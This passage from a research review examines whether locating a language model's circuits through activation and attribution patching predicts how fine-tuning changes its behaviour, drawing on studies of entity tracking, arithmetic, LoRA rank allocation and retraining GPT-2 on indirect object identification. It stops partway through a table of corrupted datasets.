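# Does locating a model's current components predict how its behaviour changes after fine-tuning?

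## What locating a component shows, and what it would have to predict

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. For language models, much of this research is localization, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and ranks the parts of the model by how much that behaviour depends on them. The ranking describes the model as it was when measured. Developers then train the model further, to add a skill, correct a fact or remove dangerous knowledge, and this changes the weights that the measurement relied on. The parts that a behaviour depends on before further training are not always the parts that the training will change, even in a model with only four weights. Much practical work assumes that they are the same.

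### The parts of a model and two ways to train it

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The running list at each token is the residual stream. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out, each layer adds to the stream twice:

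x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately, and researchers often think of it as a store of facts. Because heads and MLP layers all add their outputs to the stream, it makes sense to ask how much a single head or MLP layer contributes to the model's output.

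Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from those weights for a particular input. Most localization methods measure activations, but training changes weights, and this mismatch causes most of the difficulty in using localization to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset; in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the dataset consists of example answers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill. LoRA is the cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learn a small addition to it, so that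 a layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero at the start, and the adapter, in the words of *BaLoRA* (2026), "contributes no signal".

### Activation patching

The standard causal test for localization is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The test takes three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output:

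1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the value saved from the Louvre run.

If the answer now shifts towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. If the answer doesn't change, that information reached the output some other way. The researcher repeats the third pass for every component of interest.

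Swapping the activation changes only the landmark, whereas setting it to zero, one form of ablation, removes everything the activation held, including that the sentence is in English and that it states a location. The swap's precision also limits the result to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would identify different components in the same model.

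What a swap tests also depends on its direction. Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which is the one that shows the behaviour, and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a later component needs the outputs of both A and B, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it. If either output is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect because B's output is still intact.

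The either-or case occurs in real models. Some contain backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. A component can therefore score near zero on a sound test and still be able to produce the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the corruption method or the output measure can also change the interpretation. So which components are located can depend on these choices, even if the model is never trained again.

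### Attribution patching and circuits

Patching is slow. With n prompts and k components it needs on the order of n × k forward passes, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. Attribution patching replaces the third pass with an estimate. Write e for an activation and L for the output measure, for instance the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris". Then

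score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient ∂L/∂e taken at the clean run. In words: how far would the swap move this activation, and how steeply does the output respond to it? If the swap would move an activation from 2 to −1 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.5. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtain such scores for all components from two forward passes and one backward pass, the backward pass being the computation that yields all the gradients at once.

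The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so it is inaccurate where the relationship is curved. If the gradient is exactly zero, every score is zero whatever the component does. If the output measure is nearly flat around the clean run, an important connection gets too low a score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to average the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean one.

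Researchers turn scores into a circuit by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output through the residual stream. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the slope of L with respect to the receiver's input. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, sort the edges by absolute size and keep the top k as the candidate circuit.

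After locating a circuit, the researcher checks it by ablating the rest of the model and measuring what share of the full model's performance survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. High faithfulness means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested, though a smaller circuit or a different one might also be enough. The activations, gradients and ablation results used in this work all come from one fixed set of weights.

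### Training only what was located

The most direct practical use of these rankings is locate-then-update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, describe it as two steps: find the components critical to the target task, then freeze all the others and fine-tune. In symbols, with θ for the weights,

θ_new = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where M is a mask that holds a one for each weight in a located component and a zero for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The training objective usually has two terms, one for the new behaviour and one for keeping the old abilities intact.

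Unrestricted training on a narrow task tends to damage unrelated abilities. Training only the located components is meant to limit this damage by keeping the rest of the model fixed. People use this method to edit facts and to remove knowledge (unlearning).

But the mask comes from the model before training. Suppose a task now depends on components B₁ and B₂, but unrestricted training would shift it to A₁ and A₂. A mask built now freezes A₁ and A₂, the components that training would have used. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and report a case in which static localization did no better than a random choice of components. Zhang and colleagues are far more optimistic about such methods, but they also say that the methods' reliability depends on correct localization. That leaves open whether the localization must be correct for the present model or for the one that training will produce.

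### Four claims that sound alike

"This component matters for the behaviour" slides easily into four different claims about later training.

- Persistence: the located components still carry the behaviour after training.
- Place of change: the located components are where training makes the changes that matter.
- Guidance: training on the located components works better than training on a matched random control, meaning a randomly chosen set with the same size and mix of component types.
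- Forecast: a measurement made before training says which behaviour will change, and how much.

None of them implies the next, and a toy case is enough to show it.

### An invented example with two branches

The following model is invented. It has four weights and a single output:

output = p·q + r·s

At the start p = q = 1, r = 0 and s = 3, so the output is 1. Training should bring it to 5, and the loss is ½(output − 5)².

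Ablation shows that all of the present output comes from the p·q branch. Removing that branch reduces the output from 1 to 0, while removing the r·s branch leaves it unchanged.

Suppose we take one gradient step on all four weights. The output is 4 too low, so the gradient is −4 for p and −4 for q. For r it is −4 × 3 = −12, because s multiplies any change in r by three. For s it is zero, because r is zero. A step of size 0.05 gives p = q = 1.2 and r = 0.6, while s stays at 3. The r·s branch, which contributed nothing before the step, now contributes 1.8, more than the 1.44 from the p·q branch.

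| | p·q contributes | r·s contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step on all four weights | 1.44 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| All four weights, very small steps, to the end | about 1.9 | about 3.1 | 5 |
| Training p and q only, to the end | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Training r and s only, to the end | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The value s = 3 was chosen to produce this result. With s = 0.1, the same step leaves the r·s branch at 0.002, so p·q still contributes almost all of the output. Yet for both values of s, ablation before the step shows p·q contributing 1 and r·s contributing 0. The localization is accurate in both cases, but it can't show whether the current ranking will survive the step. The gradient on the weight r distinguishes the two cases, and ablation doesn't measure it.

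A new LoRA adapter is a real counterpart to the idle branch. Its B matrix starts at zero and its A matrix at random values, just as r is zero and s is not. Ablating the adapter at that point doesn't change the model's output, yet training updates only the adapter because W₀ is frozen. Engineers design adapters to start this way, but experiments are needed to find out how many components of an ordinary trained model resemble r·s.

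The last two rows of the table concern locate-then-update. Training the located branch p·q with r and s frozen reaches the target, with p = q = √5. Training the idle branch with p and q frozen also reaches it, with r·s = 4. Successful restricted training therefore shows that the chosen components could learn the task, but not that free training would have made the change there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach a similar conclusion about edits to a model's internal representations: a localized edit that produces the intended change is little or no evidence that the behaviour was encoded at that location. This is why the definition of guidance includes a random control.

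### Why none of the claims implies the next

A located component can remain important after fine-tuning even when most of the change happens elsewhere. After the first step, removing p·q would take away 1.44 of the model's 3.24, so the located branch still carries a large part of the behaviour. But the other branch supplied 1.8 of the total rise of 2.24.

Knowing where training will change a model also doesn't tell researchers which components to train. A researcher who knew that most of the change would occur in r·s might train only r and s. The output would reach 5, just as it would for a colleague who trained only p and q. The knowledge would save some training steps but wouldn't improve the final loss. In a large model, the changes that unrestricted training makes in one component may also work only together with changes elsewhere, which freezing the other components prevents.

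Even if training the located components beat the random control every time, that would be useful for deciding where to train but wouldn't show what the model will do afterwards. In the example, changing the target from 5 to −5 leaves the ablation result exactly the same, because ablation doesn't use the target, but one step of the same size now takes the output to −2.21. A measurement that leaves out the training data therefore can't be used to predict which of the two outcomes will follow.

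Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, describe a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma for interpretability as usually practised. The parts worth training have to be known before training, but the circuit for a new task exists only once the model has learned the task. If the task is entirely new to the model, there is no mechanism to find, and the resulting ranking of components will mislead. Chen et al. argue that a prediction also needs to account for which direction the training data will push the weights and how far. Even a perfect prediction of this kind would only identify the components that matter after training, and a separate test would still be needed to show which behaviours change and by how much.

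### Who needs which claim

Someone who wants to correct one fact in a model has to choose a layer to edit, and patching seems to offer a principled way to choose it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined whether knowing which layer carries a fact helps with that choice. The question matters more for unlearning. If the located components are merely a set that can be trained to suppress an answer, the knowledge may remain available through other components, much as a backup head compensates for a disabled one.

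Monitoring a model through its activations works only if they keep their meaning after fine-tuning. A common monitoring tool is the probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as truthfulness from a model's activations. Zhang and colleagues point out that probing treats the model as frozen. After fine-tuning, the probe still returns a reading even if the activations no longer mean what they did when the probe was built, and the reading alone doesn't reveal the change.

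Developers who retrain a model may need several of the claims to hold. Some freeze the components that matter for safety before fine-tuning on a customer's data, hoping to preserve the safe behaviour. Freezing keeps those weights unchanged, but the trainable weights can still learn to override them, so the plan needs the behaviour to persist as well as the weights. Other developers want to know whether a dataset will make the model less honest before they pay for a training run. They need a forecast, and the measurement behind it has to take the dataset into account.

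## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning: entity tracking and arithmetic

A simple way to test persistence is to locate a circuit in a model and check whether the same components still produce the behaviour in a fine-tuned version. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, and later work usually starts from their result. They studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text has said about each of several things.

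### Seven boxes and four models

Each prompt lists seven objects, each in a box labelled with a random letter, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model should complete it with the object in that box. The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the longest matching stretch of text and copying what follows. Guessing randomly among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14.

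Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B, a 2023 model that is small and weak by current standards, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all weights trainable. Although the arithmetic problems were unrelated to the box task, Goat and FLoat both scored 0.82 on it, against 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Vicuna.

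To find the circuit in Llama, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It overwrites a head's output for one receiver only, such as one later head or the final output, and so measures a single connection. The replacement values came from a prompt with different objects, labels and question. With p for the probability of the correct object,

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

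A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives a score of −0.25, and the most important connections have the most negative scores. The search covered only attention heads. It started with those that act directly on the output, then worked backwards to the heads that feed them, and so on. Every MLP layer stayed in the circuit by default.

The search returned 90 heads. Dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72, counting a head twice if it works at two positions in the prompt. They form four groups, which pass information along in this order:

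- 5 Structure Readers work where the list mentions the box in question, and collect information about that part of the list.
- 20 Position Detectors work at the box letter in the final sentence and pick up what the Structure Readers collected.
- 7 Position Transmitters carry it on to the last token.
- 40 Value Fetchers use it to find the right object and copy it to the output.

The two Position groups mostly pass along the correct object's place in the list. When Prakash et al. copied the outputs of these heads from a prompt whose correct object was third into another prompt, the model tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list, whichever box that prompt asked about. They couldn't establish what the Structure Readers encode, and named that group after the tokens its heads attend to.

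### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average over many prompts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Further training | Full model | 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
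| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored 0.01 or less in all four models. This baseline is easy to beat, because a random set will nearly always miss most of one group of heads, and the circuit produces nothing without every group. Still, the heads that tracked boxes in Llama clearly continue to do so after three different training runs, which is good evidence that components persist through fine-tuning.

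This result is weaker evidence about where the improvement came from. The full model's accuracy rose by 0.16 from Llama to Goat. The accuracy of the 72 heads on their own rose by only 0.07, from 0.66 to 0.73, and in FLoat it rose by 0.06. More than half of the improvement needed heads outside the old circuit. The faithfulness of 0.89 does not show this because it is a share of the total accuracy, most of which Llama already had before fine-tuning. Even the 0.07 may not come entirely from the 72 heads, because the test left the MLP layers intact and FLoat's training could change them too.

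### What cross-model patching improved

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another on the same prompt. They ran Goat and Llama on the same list of boxes, then replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat.

Patching in the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching in the Position Transmitters also helped substantially. Llama's later layers could evidently still use Goat's activations, which is a little surprising because arithmetic training could have changed the internal representations too much for that. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

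The result has two limitations. First, a head's output depends on both its own weights and what it receives from earlier layers. The Value Fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs in Goat already include any improvement in the position information they receive. Patching them shows that the improvement is present by that point, but the weights that produced it could be anywhere upstream. Second, the patched heads came from the much larger circuits that Prakash et al. had found in Goat and FLoat, not from the 72-head circuit in Llama.

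### The heads that the base circuit left out

Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat and in FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as roughly supersets of the original, but only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit recur in the same group in Goat, and the count for FLoat is also 54. The other 121 heads in Goat's circuit were not in the matching group before. The Structure Reader group grew from 5 heads to 39. A comparison of the published lists also shows that five of Llama's Value Fetchers are among the Position Transmitters in Goat, so some heads stayed in the circuit but changed groups.

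Some of this growth reflects the researchers' choice of how many heads to keep. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine a cutoff, and the researchers kept 90 heads in Llama but 200 in Goat and FLoat before pruning. The figure of 121 heads therefore doesn't reliably measure how many fine-tuning added.

A result in the paper's appendix supports the same point more strongly. Goat's 175-head circuit scores 0.77 when run inside the original Llama, while the full Llama scores 0.66. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama contains heads that work against the correct answer, and that ablating everything outside Goat's circuit removes their effect. Whatever the reason, Llama already contained a set of heads that tracked boxes better than the full model did before fine-tuning on arithmetic. The search in Llama did not single out this set because 72 heads already matched the full model, with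 a faithfulness of 1.00.

Tests on the base model had already showed that the circuit was incomplete. Removing the Value Fetchers reduced accuracy to zero in the isolated circuit but to 0.19 in the full Llama model. Removing the Position Transmitters reduced it to 0.02 in the circuit and 0.23 in the full model. Other heads could evidently perform part of the task, but these results didn't show which heads would matter after training on arithmetic.

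### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Llama could already track boxes fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that people normally fine-tune a model on tasks it does badly. They therefore chose arithmetic tasks that the base model, mainly Pythia-1.4B, got wrong most of the time, and fine-tuned it on those. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 46.9% on addition and subtraction within 100 and 9.9% within 500. Its scores on number sequences, least common multiples, multiplication and simple functions fell between these two.

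They located a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping the top 5% of edges. They scored the edges by attribution patching, averaging the gradient over five steps between the corrupted and the clean input. The circuits were faithful throughout, mostly above 80%, including the one found before fine-tuning.

A circuit can be highly faithful to a model that gets nine sums in ten wrong, because it can reproduce the model's wrong answers. The comparison before and after fine-tuning is therefore between a circuit for whatever Pythia does when given a sum and a later circuit for adding. To check that the starting circuits were not noise, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the examples and located the circuit again. The edges were much more stable in the pretrained model than in one with random weights.

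The change rate is the number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the starting circuit and averaged over all the transitions. If a circuit starts with 100 edges and 30, 20 and 10 of them change in three successive transitions, the change rate is 20%. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and the changes shrank as accuracy levelled off. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edge changes clustered in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. Edges changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other parameter-efficient methods, and also in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT, the largest of these models, had the highest change rates.

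Wang and colleagues contrast this with the entity-tracking result, arguing that fine-tuning rewires the connections instead of just adding components. The contrast is smaller than it looks. Prakash and colleagues compared heads, and Wang and colleagues also report high similarity for heads. Nodes will nearly always look more stable than edges, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. Prakash and colleagues don't report what share of edges survived, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well the original circuit works on its own inside the fine-tuned model.

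### Giving more capacity to the layers that changed

Wang and colleagues also used their circuits to set the ranks of LoRA adapters. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin matrices, and a higher rank allows a more complicated change to the layer. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, adds up the edge changes in each layer, and gives the five layers with the most change a rank of 32 and the others a rank of 8. The control, RandomLoRA, gives the higher rank to five layers picked at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

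| Task | Before training | LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | RandomLoRA | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract within 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Add/subtract within 500 | 9.9 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| Multiply/divide | 39.75 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

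CircuitLoRA beats a random choice of the same size on every task, usually by a few points and on sequences by more than ten. Testing whether circuits can guide fine-tuning requires this kind of control. However, some of the margin may come from tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. CircuitLoRA used separate rates for its chosen layers, and on sequences, where its margin was largest, that rate was double the rate in the other layers. The paper lists no separate rates for the random version.

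A bigger limitation for prediction from a model's current components is that the procedure needs the circuit from after fine-tuning. One has to fine-tune the model, see where the circuit changed, and then fine-tune again. The result supports using observed circuit changes to guide the second round of training, but it doesn't show whether the same five layers could have been chosen from the circuit before fine-tuning.

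### Does training change the layers that matter most?

CircuitLoRA is based on changes in the circuit. A cruder measure is how much a layer's activations differ after training. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared this measure with each layer's causal importance in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task.

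They measured change by how far each head's attention pattern had moved and how similar each layer's activations were before and after fine-tuning. They measured importance by running edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned model, keeping the top 400 edges and adding up the scores in each layer. Importance was concentrated in few layers, scoring between 0.40 and 0.74 on a scale where 0 means everything sits in one layer and 1 means an even spread. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. In every model and task, activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

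Li and colleagues describe change and importance as "only weakly correlated". They give no layer-by-layer correlation coefficient, so the claim rests on the plots and the difference in spread. One reason to expect a mismatch is that late activations include the changes from all earlier layers, carried through the residual stream, so large changes there don't show that training changed the late weights most. Attention can also change a lot in heads that the task doesn't use.

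The important components in this comparison were located after fine-tuning, so the study doesn't test whether components located beforehand are where the change happens. But it is evidence against assuming that the new behaviour is in the layers that changed most.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task usually damaged performance on an unrelated one, and that the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. They then froze the shared components and trained the rest. Performance on the other task improved in all nine combinations of model and tasks that they report, by between 2% and 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. They report no run that froze an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any large part of a model should reduce the damage somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from freezing the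 shared components in particular.

### When the important layers move upwards

In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) located important layers before and after training using causal tracing, a form of denoising patch. This method adds random noise to some input tokens, restores one layer's clean activation, and measures how much the correct answer's probability rises. If the probability is 0.05 with noise and 0.35 after the restoration, the layer's effect is 0.30. To adapt the method to long answers, they summed this effect over every token of the correct output, then expressed each layer's effect as a share of the total.

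In Llama2-7B, the largest shares for maths and code were in the lower layers. They were in higher layers in MetaMath-7B and CodeLlama-7B, versions of the same model trained further on maths problems and code respectively. The largest share for commonsense questions also moved to higher layers after training on such questions. The most important layers were therefore different after training.

Because the scores are shares, the shift could mean either that the lower layers have stopped contributing or that they contribute as much as before while the higher layers contribute more. In the second case, the old components persist and only their ranking has changed, which is close to what happened in the entity-tracking task. Comparing the raw effects before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two cases.

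Training the lower layers improved arithmetic less than training the upper ones. Zhang, Xie and Zhang trained Llama2-7B with only a few layers unfrozen and tested it on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, where the untrained model scored 3.29%. Training the two lowest layers left the score unchanged, while training the two highest raised it to 13.42%. Training the six lowest raised it to 11.14%, and training the six highest raised it to 17.22%. Training the two lowest layers also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by more than three points, whereas training the two highest barely lowered it. Training the layers with the highest tracing scores for maths in the base model would therefore have given worse results than training the layers at the other end.

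Ordinary LoRA training doesn't follow the tracing scores either. Zhang, Xie and Zhang measured how much the attention weights changed in each layer and report "minimal correlation" with the localization, again without a coefficient. Their own method uses localization to decide what to protect, and penalizes changes in the lower layers. This raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 60.58% with plain LoRA to 65.32%. But the method uses a fixed schedule as a proxy for the measured scores, with the penalty at full strength in the bottom third of the layers and fading through the middle third. The gain is therefore evidence for protecting lower layers in general, but doesn't show that measuring a particular model is worth the effort.

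### Does it depend on whether the model already had the skill?

Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. They propose that fine-tuning strengthens the existing circuit when the model already has the skill and builds a new one when it doesn't. Several of the findings fit. Before fine-tuning, Llama tracked boxes with an accuracy of 0.66, far above chance, and its circuit's heads persisted afterwards. Pythia could barely add within 500, and its circuit's edges changed. Llama2-7B scored 3.29% on AddSub, and its important layers shifted. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also cites work in which training improved a model's use of supplied text, largely by reusing mechanisms the starting model already had.

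I doubt that the evidence can carry this explanation yet. 

The two main studies differ in more than the model's prior skill. The entity-tracking study trained on arithmetic, tested on boxes, and counted attention heads but not MLP layers. The arithmetic study trained and tested on the same task and counted edges across the whole model. Any of these differences could produce the contrast in results. The training method may matter as well. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the same faithfulness ratio to test whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of example answers, preserves circuits better than SFT.

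A fairer test would hold the method fixed and vary only the starting skill. Wang and colleagues have most of what this test needs, since they use the same model and search method on addition tasks with starting accuracies from 9.9% to 46.9%. If the explanation is right, circuits should change more on tasks with lower starting accuracy. Wang and colleagues report change rates for each task but don't relate them to starting accuracy.

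Studies of skills that the base model already had also don't fit the explanation neatly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares the top 5% of edges for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the top 200 neurons, the units inside MLP layers, for tasks that include naming capitals and making verbs agree with their subjects.

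| Unit compared | Models | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the same group | Llama-7B and Goat-7B | 54 of 72 (75%) |
| Top 5% of edges, anchoring | base and instruction-tuned | 64–66% |
| Top 200 neurons, capitals | base and instruction-tuned | 14.5% and 29% |
| Top 200 neurons, verb agreement | base and instruction-tuned | 19.5% and 12% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Goat's circuit had 175 places where a head from the original circuit could reappear, while the neuron lists had only 200 places for many thousands of candidates, so even a 12% overlap is far above chance. But most of the top-ranked neurons for capitals and verb agreement changed, even though these are very basic language skills, while the pattern across layers stayed the same. Whether a mechanism "persists" seems to depend at least as much on the size of the unit counted as on what the model could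 already do.

In the anchoring study, the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model share 66–71% of their top edges. Instruction tuning therefore changed the ranking of edges only slightly more than a change of prompt type did. Circuit discovery is also unstable, so to claim that training rebuilt a circuit, one has to show more change than repeating the search produces.

I think whether a circuit persists may depend more on how much fine-tuning changed the skill than on whether the model already had it. Vicuna's score on the box task hardly changed, and the original heads recovered 0.97 of it. Goat's and FLoat's scores rose by 0.16, and the original heads recovered less of them. This is only a guess, because it rests on three models and one task.

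### Why a comparison made afterwards is not a forecast

All of these comparisons use the fine-tuned model to determine what counts as a change. This is a sensible way to study what training did, but a researcher who has only the base model cannot use it to tell which heads will join the circuit or which edges will disappear.

The box experiment shows that knowing the base circuit is not enough to predict how fine-tuning will change performance. Vicuna, Goat and FLoat were all fine-tuned from Llama-7B, so they started with the same 72 heads and the same scores. Fine-tuning on conversations left box-tracking accuracy at 0.67, while fine-tuning on arithmetic raised it to 0.82. No measurement of Llama alone could have distinguished these outcomes. A prediction that the 72 heads would still work would have been right for all three models, but it would not have identified which ones would improve.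 Measuring the distance between circuits at every training step gives a more detailed record, but it also requires the training run.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a prediction. They tested whether the circuits for single arithmetic steps could be used to choose which layers should get extra rank when fine-tuning on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which the base model scored 0.9%. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. Of the top 100 edges in the merged circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 for the two-step task, compared with 51 shared between the two single-step circuits. Accuracy was 65.5% with extra rank in the layers chosen using the merged circuit, 62.3% with random layers and 67.2% with layers chosen using the two-step task's own circuit.

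So most of the benefit was available without first training on the two-step problems, though the algorithm as written still needs circuits from before and after training on each single step. It predicts a good place to add capacity, and its three-point advantage over random layers comes from one model on one kind of problem.

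## Training a behaviour away and back again

When a head drops out of a circuit after fine-tuning, training may have destroyed the head's function or only stopped the model from using it. A single before-and-after comparison can't show which happened, but another round of training can help. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, to get a task wrong, then trained it to get the task right again. They searched for the circuit after each round.

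### The heads that choose a name

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Its main parts are:

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which detect that "Mark" has occurred twice.
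- S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "Mark".
- Name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers, which lower the score of that same name.
- Backup name movers, which take over the copying when a researcher disables the name movers.

Chhabra and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference between the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes one token e^d times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small started with an average difference of 3.55 in favour of the right name, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The original circuit recovered 87% of the full model's performance.

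### More training on the same task

Chhabra and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 6,360 correct sentences built from fifteen templates, for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They located the circuit again at several points during training. They also ran the original circuit on its own inside the fine-tuned model. The last column shows how far the new circuit's logit difference is from the original circuit's.

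| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Gap between new and original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

If the new heads help rather than hinder, the original heads supplied about 9.3 of the 11.56 after three epochs and about 26.2 of the 26.83 after a hundred. The circuit kept growing, but the added heads contributed less and less. This is strong evidence that the original circuit persists, but the case is an easy one. The model already preferred the right name before fine-tuning, so most of the rise is extra confidence, and Chhabra and colleagues measured the rise on the same kind of templated sentences they trained on.

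Amplification here means the strengthening of existing heads. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, paid less attention to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. Head 10 in layer 10 had been a backup, but after three epochs it worked as an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which work against the correct answer, also grew stronger, and the original circuit diagram gave no reason to expect this.

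One possible explanation involves self-repair, in which other heads make up for a disabled one. Chhabra and colleagues estimate it from

change in logit difference ≈ −(head's direct effect) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, the other heads have made up the remaining 1.5, an effect called self-repair. For head 9 in layer 9, self-repair grew steadily with fine-tuning and then shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that training produced more backup heads, but they didn't test this. Growing self-repair complicates comparing ablation scores over time, because a head can contribute more after training and still appear no more important when a researcher removes it alone.

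### Three corrupted datasets, one of which did nothing

Chhabra and colleagues then used the circuit to design three sets of wrong sentences, each meant to disrupt particular heads.

| Dataset | Example ending | Intended target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Moving | "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | copying by name movers | many names score almost equally after 3 epochs |
| Subject Duplication | "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | S-inhibition heads and name movers | logit difference falls from 3.55 to −11.06 after 5 epochs |
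| Duplication | "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | duplicate-token and induction heads | no significant change |

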